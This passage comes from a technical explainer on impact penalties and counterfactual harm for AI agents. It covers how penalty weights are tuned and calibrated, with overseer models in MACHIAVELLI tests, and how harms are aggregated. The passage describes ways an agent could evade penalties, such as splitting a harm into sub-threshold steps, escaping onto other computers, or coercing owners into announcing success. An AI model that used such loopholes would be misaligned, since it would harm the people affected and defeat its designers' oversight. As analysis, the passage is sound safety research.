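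The calculation starts with a default action, written ā, which the designer chooses. After the agent takes action a and outcome y follows, the model uses both facts to update the probabilities of the hidden factors. It then replaces a with ā, leaves the hidden factors alone, and works out how likely each alternative outcome y* would have been. The **counterfactual harm** is the average shortfall in the person's utility U:

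h(a, y) = Σ P(y* | a, y) max(0, U(ā, y*) − U(a, y))

As in relative reachability, the max means that only losses count. Benefit has the same formula with the two utilities swapped. To judge an action beforehand, the agent averages h over the action's possible outcomes.

Expected benefit minus expected harm equals the difference in expected utility between the action and the default. An agent that maximises expected utility will therefore accept any amount of extra harm in return for the same amount of extra benefit. To change this, Richens and colleagues replace U with the **harm-penalised utility**

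V = U − λh

Here the weight λ is the agent's harm aversion. The agent accepts one more unit of expected harm only if expected benefit rises by at least 1 + λ units, which is two units when λ = 1.

### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Suppose a disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom survive anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. Richens and colleagues assume the allergy is equally common among patients who would have recovered without treatment and those who would not. The table shows what happens to 100 patients, with a utility of 1 for survival and 0 for death.

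| | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survive | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| Die, and would have died untreated | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| Die, but would have survived untreated | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Expected harm per patient | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Expected benefit per patient | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Harm-penalised utility | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 − 0.1λ |

An agent that considers only survival is indifferent between the treatments, but any positive λ makes it choose Treatment 1. Richens and colleagues say that doctors would choose it too.

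In the same example, setting λ too high leads to more deaths. If only Treatment 2 is available, an agent with λ above 3 leaves the patients untreated, because 0.8 − 0.1λ is less than 0.5. For every 100 patients, it avoids causing 10 deaths, but 30 more patients die overall.

### Harm aversion and risk aversion

A standard way to make an agent cautious is to subtract a multiple of the variance from the expected result. Richens and colleagues use an investment example to show how this differs from harm aversion. Alice has put $80 into the stock market. Her return follows a bell curve with a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100, so there is about a 16% chance that it will be negative. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by any factor up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 to the return whatever happens, or cancel the investment and give her back the $80. The default is to leave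 the investment as it is.

An assistant that maximises the expected return multiplies the investment by 20, which turns a loss of $100 into a loss of $2,000. A risk-averse assistant may cancel the investment instead. With a weight of 0.004 on the variance, cancelling scores 80, the clever trade scores 110 − 40 = 70, and the best multiple scores 62.5. Yet Alice could have expected $100 if the assistant had done nothing, and the trade would have given her $10 more in every case. Richens and colleagues found that the risk-averse assistant never makes the trade, whatever the weight. The variance includes all the market's swings, so the assistant will sacrifice Alice's money to reduce swings it did not cause.

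A harm-averse assistant never cancels the investment, because the trade always leaves Alice $10 better off and so causes no harm, whereas cancelling has an expected harm of about $51, since the investment would often have earned more than $80. But the assistant can still take large risks. Multiplying the investment by 20 has an expected return of $2,000 and an expected harm of about $158, so the assistant does it until λ reaches about 11.9. Most people would want an assistant to avoid that gamble at a much lower λ, so a designer may need to penalise risk as well as harm.

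### Objectives that look only at outcomes

Richens and colleagues proved that an objective that avoids causal models by giving a lower score to whatever tends to be harmful, such as a death after Treatment 2, cannot work in every environment. Their theorem covers any *factual* objective, meaning one that depends only on the context, the action and the outcome. For every such objective, there is some change in how actions lead to outcomes after which the agent may choose a needlessly harmful action, even if it is retrained. An action is needlessly harmful if another action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm.

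The theorem assumes that the agent has at least two actions besides the default. It also assumes that outcomes matter enough for learning to be useful, meaning that for any two of these actions, the best outcome of one is better for the person than the worst outcome of the other. For any positive λ, the harm-penalised utility never leads to needless harm in this sense, provided the agent calculates h with the right causal model.

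The two treatments show why the theorem holds. Suppose the allergy to Treatment 2 now affects only patients who would have died anyway, while Treatment 1 kills only patients who would have survived untreated. A trial could still find 80% survival with either treatment and 50% without. The designer's objective would give the same scores as before and still favour Treatment 1, which is now the harmful one.

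The theorem does not show how likely such a change is. Its proof also relies on actions with exactly equal expected utility. If Treatment 1 saved even slightly more patients than the alternatives, choosing it would no longer count as needlessly harmful, however many patients it killed. The result therefore supports the claim that outcome data can't reveal harm more strongly than the claim that ordinary objectives will often cause it.

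### Choosing a drug dose

Richens and colleagues also applied harm aversion to a published model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. The model predicts how much a patient's symptoms improve at each dose, and other researchers had fitted it to data from randomised trials. Utility was the improvement in symptoms, and the default was a dose of zero.

The dose with the greatest expected improvement was 19.3 mg a day. With λ = 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Near the top of the curve, small improvements came with large increases in harm, so a dose with 2% less improvement had 90% less expected harm, and one with 0.2% less improvement had half the expected harm.

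These percentages refer to a very small amount of harm. With the parameters listed in the paper, the expected harm at 19.3 mg is about 0.005 points on the symptom scale, compared with an expected improvement of about 10.4 points. Under the model, only about 0.4% of patients would have had milder symptoms without the drug. Because the expected harm is so small, even λ = 100 changes the dose by just 2 mg. The calculation leaves out the drug's side effects, which are what many patients would mean by harm.

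The model was more useful for showing how risk aversion can fail. In the original model, the variance rises with the dose, so a risk-averse agent also chooses a lower dose and does less harm. Richens and colleagues then imagined a population in which untreated patients vary a lot and higher doses reduce the variation. There, the risk-averse agent chose a dose with less expected improvement and more expected harm than the dose chosen by an agent that maximised improvement.

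### Causing an outcome below the default

Beckers and colleagues use causal models too, but their default is a level of utility instead of an action. On their definition, an event harms someone if it meets two conditions:

1. The person's utility is below the default utility.
2. The event, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

They call the harm *strict* if, in addition, the alternative would not have led to something even worse.

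"Caused" here has the technical meaning given by Halpern's theory of actual causation. To test whether an event caused an outcome, we change the event in the model and check whether the outcome changes, but we may hold other facts as they actually were. This solves the problem of pre-emption. Eve did not actually rob Bob, so we can hold that fixed while removing Alice's theft. Bob then keeps his clubs, so Alice harmed him. When Alice merely keeps her own clubs, the default utility is Bob's utility without clubs, so she does not harm him.

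Richens and colleagues get the same answer for the theft with a second version of their measure, which ignores chosen causal paths, in this case the one by which Alice's theft prevents Eve's. Beckers and colleagues objected that the method has no rule for choosing which paths to ignore. Two of Richens and colleagues' examples seem to support this objection. In one, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing $2. In the other, Alice shoots Bob because Eve is about to torture him to death. The two cases have identical causal models, but Richens and colleagues ignore the path through Eve only in the first, because intuitively the theft harmed Bob and the shot did not. An agent would need a rule for choosing the path beforehand, whereas philosophers can choose it after deciding what the answer should be.

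People can also disagree about the default utility. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that will hit a stationary car in eight seconds. It is designed to allow its driver, Bob, ten seconds to react. Since there is too little time, it steers into the safety fence without alerting him, and he is injured. His utility is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if he hits the fence and 0 if he hits the other car. If the default utility is 1, the car harmed Bob, but not strictly, since doing nothing would have been worse. Bob answers that he could have driven around the obstacle if alerted. If the model includes this option and Bob is right about his driving, the harm is strict.

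When harm is measured against a default action, the same dispute affects the amount of harm, which is 0 compared with doing nothing and 0.5 compared with alerting Bob.

### The drowning soldier

Richens and colleagues described a case in which the two definitions give different answers. A soldier is drowning, and his officer has a duty to help if he can. Two enemy sharpshooters are watching. The first will shoot the soldier if the officer tries to rescue him, and the second will shoot the soldier if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier.

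For Richens and colleagues, the natural comparison is with a rescue attempt. In that case, the first sharpshooter would have killed the soldier, whose utility would still have been 0, so the officer's harm is zero.

Beckers and colleagues' definition gives a different answer if the default is that the soldier lives. His utility is below the default, which meets the first condition. For the second, we may hold fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire. If the officer then attempts the rescue, the second sharpshooter does not fire either, and the soldier survives. The officer's decision therefore caused the death and harmed the soldier. The harm is also strict, because a rescue attempt with nothing held fixed would have left him no worse off.

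Zero seems the better answer for an agent choosing what to do, since neither choice could have saved the soldier. However, the results depend heavily on the model. In Richens and colleagues' equations, the soldier dies whenever nobody rescues him. Once the officer stays on the bank, the second sharpshooter's bullet makes no difference, so neither definition would count it as harmful. For the bullet to count as harmful, as it should, the model has to distinguish between drowning and being shot.

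Beckers and colleagues give their own example against default actions. A doctor prescribes the recommended drug, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction that is far worse than the illness. If the default is to follow the guidelines, the doctor took the default action, so the harm is zero. Richens and colleagues replied that a default is only a point of comparison, and that someone who asks whether the drug harmed the patient should compare it with no treatment. With that default, the definition can handle the example, but the right default then depends on the question as well as the situation.

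In later work, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern measured how far an outcome falls short of what the alternatives would have caused, with the default utility as a cap. According to Richens and colleagues, this measure compares each patient's outcome with the best alternative for that patient, so even Treatment 1 causes harm, because some patients who die would have survived with Treatment 2. With the figures above and a simple average over patients, which Beckers and colleagues do not always use, both treatments have a harm of 0.16, so the measure no longer distinguishes them. Checking every alternative also takes too much computation in large models. Beckers and colleagues expected that models of harm would usually have only a few variables, but even the drug model has a continuous range of doses.

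### What behaviour reveals about expected harm

If an agent uses a causal model to estimate harm, people may want to check its estimates without seeing the model. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) asked how much an observer could learn from the agent's decisions and their results. They assumed that the agent correctly predicts how often each decision leads to each outcome, and that outcomes are either good or bad for the person. Even then, the observer can only narrow the agent's estimate of harm to a range.

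Let p be the chance of a good outcome after the agent's decision and p₀ the chance after the default. The expected harm must lie between

max(0, p₀ − p) and min(p₀, 1 − p)

For both treatments, p is 0.8 and p₀ is 0.5, so the range is 0 to 0.2. (The formula printed in the paper is different and appears to be a mistake. It gives the range for the chance that the person would do well under both decisions, which is 0.3 to 0.5 here and excludes the true harms of 0 and 0.1.)

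Two medical assistants could therefore prescribe the same treatment to the same patients while one expects to harm nobody and the other expects to kill 20 in every 100 who would otherwise have lived. The range of possible expected harm is narrower when treatment nearly always works. If 99% of treated patients survive, the expected harm can't be more than 0.01.

Richens and colleagues suggested using the upper limit as the penalty when the causal model is unknown. This is safe in that the agent never underestimates harm. But the upper limit is 0.2 for both treatments, so the agent would again be indifferent between them.

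### What the designer has to supply

To penalise harm this way, a designer needs a causal model, a default and a utility for each person the agent might affect. The causal model is the hardest to get, because nobody can observe the same patient with and without a treatment. Even a perfect trial leaves the harm uncertain, so the designer has to add assumptions about how the treatment works.

The default can be a no-op, as in many side-effect penalties, but it can also be a placebo, a clinical guideline or whatever the agent has a duty to do. For agents that make a series of decisions, Richens and colleagues suggested subtracting λh from the reward at every step, with the standard treatment as the default. Their formula compares only the immediate rewards of the chosen and standard treatments, so it would not penalise a drug that makes the patient worse a month later, much as the stepwise inaction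 baseline does not penalise delayed damage.

Their formula uses the utility of the agent's user, so it would not have penalised the cancellation at the gym. Andrew moved up the waitlist, so the harm to him was zero. The designer would have to include the stranger's utility too, and decide how to combine harms to different people. Suppose a place is worth 1 to the stranger, the default is to leave the waitlist alone, and there is a 10% chance that the stranger would have lost the place anyway. The expected harm of the cancellation is then 0.9. The assistant's causal model would have had to include the fact that the booking belonged to somebody who wanted it, but the designer would not have needed to foresee the cancellation itself.

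## Setting the weight of the penalty

If cancelling the stranger's place moves Andrew up one position, worth 1, and has an expected harm of 0.9, the gym assistant leaves the waitlist alone when λ is above about 1.1. If the designer had scored each position as 10 and the same harm as 0.9, λ would have to be above about 11 to produce the same behaviour, even though nothing at the gym is different.

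For any penalty R, multiplying both u and λ by a positive number c leaves the best plan unchanged, because the agent then maximises cu − cλR, which is c times the old total. Turner and colleagues proved this for attainable utility preservation. We therefore can't tell how cautious an agent is from a weight of 5 unless we know the size of its task rewards. Lindner and colleagues pointed out that λ usually has to convert the penalty into units of reward as well as express how much the designer cares about side effects.

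Counterfactual harm avoids the problem when the agent helps and harms the same person, because that person's utility measures both. If the agent harms someone else, as at the gym, the designer again has to decide how many units of one person's utility are worth a unit of another's.

Turner and colleagues suggested that, loosely speaking, λ expresses how wrong the designer believes the task reward might be. This suggests a higher weight for a hastily written reward, but not how much higher. (The weight p/(1 − p), derived earlier from uncertainty about the true objective, is an exact number, but only for an agent that will learn that objective at a random time.)

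### What the scale term fixes

The scale term in attainable utility preservation turns the penalty into a proportion, so the penalty doesn't depend on the units of the auxiliary rewards. λ is then the amount of task reward that a 100% change cancels, so its value still depends on the units of the task reward.

The scale term also gives λ an upper limit. In the 2019 gridworlds, the penalty for ending the episode equals the scale, so an agent receives 1 − λ for reaching the goal. Doing nothing earns 0 and has no penalty, so with λ above 1 the agent never finishes. The limit equals the reward for the goal, so a goal worth 10 would give a limit of 10, and the designer can work it out without running the agent.

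No such formula gives the lowest safe weight, so Turner and colleagues had to find it by experiment. No single weight made their model-free agent behave well in every world. It left its off-switch alone only when λ was above 1, but at those weights it would never reach the goal in the other worlds.

### Lowering the weight until the agent acts

One way to find λ is to start with a weight so high that the agent does nothing, and lower it until the agent does something useful. Turner and colleagues thought this could reduce the risk of deploying an agent that is not cautious enough. Armstrong and Levinstein had already thought the procedure unsafe, because the designers might lower the weight a million times without any effect, and the next step might then skip the safe range and land in the dangerous one.

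Suppose their spam-filtering AI can either use a careful filter, which stops 80% of spam and has a penalty of 1, or shut down the internet, which stops all spam and has a penalty of 100. The agent prefers the filter to doing nothing when the penalty weight λ is below 0.8, and prefers it to the shutdown when λ is above 0.2/99, or about 0.002. Between these limits, it filters spam as intended. The range is easy to find because the upper limit is about 400 times the lower one.

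Armstrong and Levinstein's main objection was that such a range may not exist. If people can see that the AI has acted, they may report and discuss it, which may affect economic policy or the future development of AI. This publicity could add the same amount to the penalty of every plan except doing nothing.

| Penalty from publicity | Total for the filter | Total for the shutdown | Weights at which the agent filters spam |
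|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 0.002 to 0.8 |
| 90 | 91 | 190 | 0.002 to 0.0088 |
| 500 | 501 | 600 | None |

In the second row, a designer who lowers λ from 1 in steps of 0.01 sees the agent do nothing at every value down to 0.01, then shut down the internet at 0. In the third row, smaller steps would not help, because the agent switches directly from doing nothing to shutting down the internet when λ falls to about 0.0017.

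With these three options, a safe range exists only if the careful plan achieves more task utility per unit of penalty than the drastic one. Publicity makes this less likely because it adds proportionally more to a small penalty than to a large one. (The chemical plant described earlier had no safe weight for a different reason, which was that the poisonous reaction had the lower penalty.)

Halving λ each time would have found the range in the second row. But Lindner and colleagues warned that other common tuning procedures can also skip the safe range, and the designer does not know beforehand how narrow it is. Naiff and Goel added that people may not recognise when they have left the safe range, because the agent may foresee long-term effects that people do not.

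The gridworlds are too simple to settle this disagreement. No one in them hears about the agent's actions and reacts, and the agent has few drastic plans to choose from. Gradually lowering the penalty's weight seems reasonable for a robot that can at worst break some vases, but not for a system whose first mistake could be irreversible.

### Leaving the intended effect out of the penalty

Armstrong and Levinstein thought that people can define the good they want from an AI more easily than all the harm they fear. They therefore suggested exempting the intended effect from the penalty, so that designers do not have to lower the penalty's weight, λ, to allow it.

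In the simplest version, the AI's only intended effect is to send a message, O. If the AI is off, a backup system sends a random message instead, so there is a tiny chance that the same message would appear without the AI. The penalty then compares only worlds that contain this message:

R = max over w of |P(V_w | X, O) − P(V_w | ¬X, O)|

As before, X means that the AI is on, and V_w stands for the values of the chosen variables in world w. The effects of people reading the message occur whether the AI is on or off, so they cancel out. An escape onto other computers happens only when the AI is on, so it incurs a penalty. In the spam example, if the output is a list of messages to block, publicity about the list also cancels out and the wide range of weights returns.

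The drawback is that nothing protects people from the message itself, which Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledged could still be very dangerous. For example, a recipe for a medicine that slowly poisons patients incurs no more penalty than a recipe for one that cures them.

Their second version exempts a successful result instead of the message. Suppose the owners want stock market advice. They promise that if they are ten times richer in a year, they will announce that the AI's advice was good. The penalty compares worlds where they announce this after advice from the AI with worlds where they announce it after a lucky message from another source, such as a person or a chatbot. Advice that enriched them by wrecking the economy should now incur a penalty, because a lucky guess would rarely wreck the economy.

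The owners' announcement of success is easier to define than their actual goal. Making the announcement the AI's goal would be dangerous, because the AI could force the owners to announce success. Armstrong and Levinstein considered the announcement safe to use as a condition, because without an AI the owners would have no reason to make a false one.

This version works best when success without the AI is not too unlikely. Armstrong and Levinstein's example was a choice among a thousand stocks, where a random pick has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the best. But a random message has almost no chance of containing a cure for cancer, and a world in which it did would be so strange that making the AI's world resemble it would offer little protection. The exemption still covers any harm that usually comes with success.

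They also described how to get a large effect without exempting the output from the penalty. To deflect an asteroid with a laser, one AI supplies the horizontal coordinate and another the vertical one. Each is designed to optimize only for the unlikely case in which the other is off. In that case the laser will miss, so giving the correct coordinate has a low impact. Both AIs therefore give correct coordinates and the laser hits, but neither has an incentive to hide something dangerous in its answer. The arrangement fails if the AIs can see each other, because each then has to act as if something it can observe were false.

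### Constraints and budgets

A designer could also avoid λ by limiting the penalty directly, with either an impact budget or what Amodei and colleagues called "common-sense constraints". We can compare these with a weighted penalty by using the spam filter without publicity and changing only how much the task is worth.

| Rule | Task worth 1,000 times less | Original task | Task worth 1,000 times more |
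|---|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint, R = 0 | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| Budget, R at most 10 | Filters spam | Filters spam | Filters spam |
| Penalty, λ = 0.1 | Does nothing | Filters spam | Shuts down the internet |

The constraint and the budget ignore the size of the task reward, so a designer can't break them by choosing the wrong units. But the constraint rules out even a good filter, just as it ruled out the omelette. (Strict priority among harms, where no amount of a lesser harm outweighs a greater one, is similarly rigid.)

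The budget gives the best result in this table, but the agent has no reason to leave any of it unused. If it could stop one more spam message by raising its penalty from 1 to 10, it would. With the weighted penalty, it would compare that gain with the damage. The designer also has to choose the budget in units of R, which is difficult when R is an average over billions of states.

Lindner and colleagues noted that λ can be seen as the Lagrange multiplier of an implied constraint, so a suitable weight can lead to the same plan as a budget. Without publicity, any λ between 0.002 and 0.8 gives the same result as a budget of 10. When publicity adds 500, no weight makes the agent choose the filter, but a budget of 550 does.

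This only works if the budget applies to the penalty for what actually happens. If it applies to the average penalty, the agent can shut down the internet with probability 0.9. The average penalty is then 540, which is within the budget, and the average task utility is 0.9 instead of 0.8.

### Searching for the weight in test worlds

Researchers often choose λ by **grid search**. They list some candidate weights, train an agent with each and keep the weight whose agent scores best. They also have to decide which score to use.

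To search a list of weights for the best one, the designer needs a measure of what they want that is separate from both the agent's total and the penalty R. Because R is never negative, the highest total an agent can reach never increases as λ rises, so a search for the highest total would favour the lowest weight on the list. A search for the lowest R would favour a weight so high that the agent does nothing.

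Turner and colleagues had such a measure, the hidden score, because they had built the test worlds. To write it, they had to know which side effect to avoid, such as a crate in a corner. A designer who could write a similar score for a real factory could use it as the robot's reward and would not need an impact penalty.

The designer can avoid this problem by scoring the agent only in test worlds and then using the same weight elsewhere. Some evidence supports this approach. Turner and colleagues used λ = 0.67 in all five of their gridworlds, and the full version of their method passed every test. But the worlds were small and similar, and completing the task was always worth 1.

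Lindner and colleagues recommended testing the agent in a series of environments that increasingly resemble the real one. For example, designers could run a trading system on historical prices and then give it extreme inputs. A weight that works in these tests may still be too low if a drastic plan is possible in the real world but not in the tests. The spam filter would look safe even at λ = 0 if it were tested on a network where it had no way to shut down the internet.

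### Adjusting the weight during use

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a method that changes λ while the agent is working. A main AI model gives each possible action a utility score, and several overseers score the same actions. The penalty adds up how far each overseer's score for an action differs from its score for a safe baseline action. This is the attainable utility preservation penalty with the overseers' scores in place of Q-values and no scale term.

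The agent takes the action with the highest utility after subtracting λ times the penalty. It then receives a loss between 0 and 1 that measures how bad the outcome was, and the weight changes by

η(loss − α)

Here α is the average loss the designer will accept, and η sets how fast λ adjusts. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.05, a bad outcome with a loss of 1 adds 0.095 to λ, and a step with no loss subtracts 0.005. Nineteen steps with no loss therefore cancel one bad outcome, so λ stays level on average when one step in twenty goes wrong.

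The designer does not need to know the right units, because λ rises until the penalty is large enough to matter. If the utility scores were ten times larger, λ would have to rise about ten times as far, and more bad outcomes could happen before it did.

The method comes with a guarantee. Let λ₀ be the starting weight and λ̄ a weight at which the agent always takes the baseline action. After n steps,

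average loss ≤ α + [(λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1]/n

The proof relies on the fact that every loss above α raises λ, so a high average loss would require a very high λ. But once λ reaches λ̄, the agent takes only the baseline action, which has no loss, so λ cannot rise further. With λ̄ = 1, λ₀ = 0 and the values of η and α above, the average loss is at most 0.16 after 100 steps and 0.061 after 1,000. This holds for any sequence of situations.

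The proof assumes that a baseline action with zero loss is always available, but a no-op in a moving car would not have zero loss. It also assumes that the overseers always distinguish other actions from the baseline. If they gave a harmful action the same scores as the baseline, its penalty would be zero, and no weight could prevent the action.

The agent must also learn the exact loss after each step. A limited delay only makes the bound looser at first, and random errors that average to zero matter less over time. But if the errors consistently understate harm, the average loss can stay above the target indefinitely.

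The method was tested on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games in which players can gain rewards by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the available actions, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers, each concerned with one ethical issue, such as honesty or fairness. The baseline was the action with the fewest ethical violations, and the loss was the number of violations above that minimum. The table shows averages over ten runs of 100 steps in each of two games, with η = 0.1 and λ starting at 0.

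| Rule | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| α = 0.05 | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| α = 0.10 | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| α = 0.15 | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

Violations stayed close to the target or below it. The agent with α = 0.15 earned about as much as the agent with no penalty in the first game, but about a fifth less in the second. Stricter targets led to higher weights, as expected. In the first game, λ reached an average maximum of 0.82 with α = 0.05 and 0.49 with α = 0.15.

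The violation counts came from separate calls to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also rated the actions. The results therefore show that the rule can keep the measured violation rate near its target, but not that the measurements were right. Like grid search, the method still needs a true performance score, but only for actions the agent has taken. Scoring those actions is easier than predicting every side effect, but some harms go unnoticed. If nobody reported the stranger's lost place at the gym, the cancellation would count as a step without a violation, and λ would fall.

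A long run of clean steps could push λ below zero, and the agent would then be rewarded for departing from the baseline. The designer can prevent this by setting a minimum of zero for λ, which does not affect the guarantee.

The rule finds the limit of the safe range by repeatedly exceeding it. It lowers λ a little after each step without harm, so the agent becomes bolder until something goes wrong. This may be acceptable when the worst outcome is a lie in a text game. But the guarantee covers only the average loss, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* acknowledges that the method is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes. An agent that shut down the internet once in a thousand steps would still be well within a target of 5%.

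## Adding up many small harms

The guarantee for the text-game agent applies to its average loss, but harms can also be combined in other ways. Whenever a plan affects several people or takes several steps, the penalty R has to combine the separate harms into one number, and the rule used to combine them can determine who gets hurt.

Suppose an agent has two equally useful plans for doing its task. One makes 1,000 people lose 0.01 units of utility each, perhaps through a short delay. The other makes one person lose 5 units, perhaps through an injury.

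| Rule | Penalty for harming the 1,000 | Penalty for harming the one | Whom the agent harms | Small harms needed to equal the large one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 10 | 5 | The one | 500 |
| Sum of square roots | 100 | 2.2 | The one | About 22 |
| Sum of squares | 0.1 | 25 | The 1,000 | 250,000 |
| Threshold of 0.05 | 0 | 5 | The 1,000 | No number is enough |
| Strict priority for serious harms | 0 serious, 10 minor | 5 serious | The 1,000 | No number is enough |

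Under the threshold rule, harms below 0.05 do not count. Under **strict priority**, also called lexicographic priority, the agent compares plans by their serious harms (here, those of 1 or more) and considers minor harms only to break a tie. Changing the weight λ can't make the rules agree, because λ multiplies both penalties by the same number.

The choice of rule also affects how an agent distributes harm. If the agent has to cause two units of harm, a sum of squares gives a penalty of 4 when one person bears both units and 2 when two people bear one each, so the agent spreads the harm out. With a sum of square roots, the penalties are about 1.4 and 2, so the agent concentrates the harm on one person. Few designers would choose that on purpose, but a penalty that levels off as damage grows, such as relative reachability, has a similar effect.

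### Splitting one harm into many

An agent can get around some of these rules without reducing the harm. Suppose it makes one person lose 1 unit, either all at once or in 25 steps of 0.04.

| Rule | Penalty for one step of 1 | Penalty for 25 steps of 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of square roots | 1 | 5 |
| Sum of squares | 1 | 0.04 |
| Threshold of 0.05 | 1 | 0 |
| Strict priority | 1 serious | 1 minor |

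The person ends up equally badly off in both cases. But an agent that maximises u − λR will prefer the 25 steps under the last three rules, unless the extra steps reduce its task utility too much. A designer can cause the same problem by accident. If a harm builds up steadily and the designer makes the time steps ten times shorter, a sum of squares falls to a tenth.

The remedy is to keep a running total of the harm to each person and base the penalty on how much that total rises. If f is the rule for a single harm and H is the person's total so far, a further harm h adds

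f(H + h) − f(H)

to the penalty. With squares, the first step of 0.04 adds 0.0016 and the last adds 1 − 0.96², or about 0.078. All 25 steps together add exactly 1. With the threshold, the first step adds nothing, the second takes the total to 0.08 and adds all of it, and every later step adds 0.04, which again comes to 1.

To add up the small harms to each person, the agent has to recognise the same person from one step to the next, even if that person uses several accounts. The designer also has to include the running totals in the state, because otherwise the penalty depends on history and the problem is no longer a Markov decision process. Someone also has to decide how long the totals last. If they never expire, an assistant that delays a gym member by a minute a week will eventually count as having seriously harmed them. If they reset every January, the agent can keep a serious harm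 from counting as serious by doing half of it in December and half in the new year.

Running totals don't stop the agent from splitting a harm among people. If it takes 0.04 from each of 25 people, the threshold rule still gives a penalty of zero. Whether this is a fault depends on whether small losses to different people add up to something serious.

### Headaches and lives

Alastair Norcross argued in *Comparing Harms* (1997) that small harms do add up, and that enough headaches would be worse than a death. He pointed out that a lower speed limit would save lives and only inconvenience a great many drivers, yet most people do not think society is obliged to impose one. They seem to accept already that small conveniences can outweigh a life.

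The main objection is that drivers accept a small risk in return for their own convenience, whereas in the original choice one person dies to spare other people's headaches. This difference matters less for software that millions of people use, because its designer sets a policy without knowing whom it will hurt, as a government does when it sets a speed limit.

Alex Voorhoeve's *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014) defends a middle position called **limited aggregation**, in which a harm counts only if it is large enough compared with the largest harm on the other side. For example, saving many people from being permanently bedridden can be more important than saving one person from death, but saving any number of people from a very minor harm cannot. Limited aggregation probably matches most people's judgements better than a plain sum does.

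It is also hard to put into a utility function. Suppose a harm counts only if it is at least a twentieth as large as the largest competing harm, and consider three plans:

- A: one person loses 5.
- B: 100 people lose 0.5 each, or 50 in total.
- C: 10,000 people lose 0.05 each, or 500 in total.

The agent chooses A over B and B over C, because all the harms count in both comparisons. But it chooses C over A, because the losses of 0.05 are too small to count against a loss of 5. No utility function can represent these preferences, because A would need a higher utility than B, B a higher utility than C, and C a higher utility than A.

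Voorhoeve accepted that the right choice between two options can depend on which others are available. A person can accept that, but R compares one plan with a baseline, and the result does not depend on the other available plans. A sum of squares with running totals seems a reasonable substitute. It gives priority to large harms and never produces a cycle, though 250,001 short delays would still outweigh the injury.

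The choice of rule most affects plans that make a tiny difference to enormous numbers of people. Curran argues in *Longtermism and aggregation* that doubts about adding up small claims conflict with longtermism, which gives great moral weight to improving the prospects of people in the very far future.

### Small chances of grave harm

Strict priority becomes much more restrictive when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose an agent first minimises the chance of killing anyone and considers its task only when plans tie on that risk. If fetching medicine adds one chance in a billion of a fatal accident, the agent stays at home, however many people need the medicine. Two plans almost never carry exactly the same risk, so the task would hardly ever affect the agent's choice.

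Lee-Stronach's *Morality, Uncertainty* examines this problem for moral theories that absolutely forbid certain acts. A theory that forbids any risk of such an act forbids practically everything, while one that forbids only acts certain to break the rule permits practically everything, because nothing is certain. A fixed limit on the probability would fall between these extremes, but an agent can also get around it by splitting a risky act into several that each stay under the limit.

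Suppose the limit is 1% and the agent runs a 0.5% risk of torturing a child every week. Each week's risk is permissible, but the combined risk is about 1.5% after three weeks and about 23% after a year. Lee-Stronach proves that this problem is general. A theory that judges the risk of each act without comparing it with the alternatives can't simultaneously forbid some risky acts, permit others, give an answer in every case, and treat a series of acts the same way as a single equivalent act. Lee-Stronach argues that other absolutist theories can avoid the problem by using less orthodox rules for decisions under risk.

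A fixed probability limit also ignores the size of the harm. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The paralysis argument*, imagine somebody about to press a button that gives them a modest benefit but has a chance, just below the limit, of killing one person. They then learn that the button would kill a million people with the same probability. Surely they should think again, but the rule gives the same answer. Using expected harm, which is the probability multiplied by the size of the harm, avoids this problem, but it allows a large enough benefit to outweigh a small chance of a death, which strict priority was meant to prevent.

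### Ranked utilities

Nayebi approximates strict priority by giving finite weights to the five parts of the agent's utility:

U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅

The five parts reward, in order, deferring to people, keeping the off-switch usable, telling the truth, having a low impact and doing the task. The weights decrease from α₁ to α₅, and the gaps between them are meant to be large enough that no gain on a lower part can make up for violating a higher one. Nayebi proves that, for a single decision and with suitable gaps, the best policy always waits for human approval, says only true things and has an impact penalty of zero. It then does the task as well as these requirements allow.

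The ratio α₄/α₅ has the role of λ. If task utility lies between −B and B, Nayebi requires

α₄/α₅ > 2B/|c_min|

The agent can gain at most 2B on its task, so for the priority to hold, |c_min| must be the smallest impact penalty that the designer wants to rule out. With B = 1, ruling out penalties of 0.5 or more requires a ratio above 4, and ruling out penalties of 0.01 or more requires a ratio above 200. No finite ratio can rule out every impact, however slight. This keeps the agent from being paralyzed, since it can still accept a sufficiently tiny risk, but it also means that the priority doesn't cover impacts with penalties below some threshold.

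Ranking impact above the task doesn't determine how harms add up within the impact penalty. Nayebi averages the changes in a set of auxiliary utilities, each between 0 and 1. With 1,000 utilities, reducing one from 1 to 0 gives a penalty of 0.001, and so does lowering all of them by 0.001. The average is the plain sum divided by 1,000, so it trades harms off against each other in the same way. Adding more utilities also shrinks the penalty for destroying any one of them, so the designer has to weight impact further above the task to prevent that loss.

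Small gains cause another difficulty when the agent makes many decisions, because later rewards can add up to more than a violation costs now. Nayebi's theorem for several rounds therefore requires each safety margin to exceed

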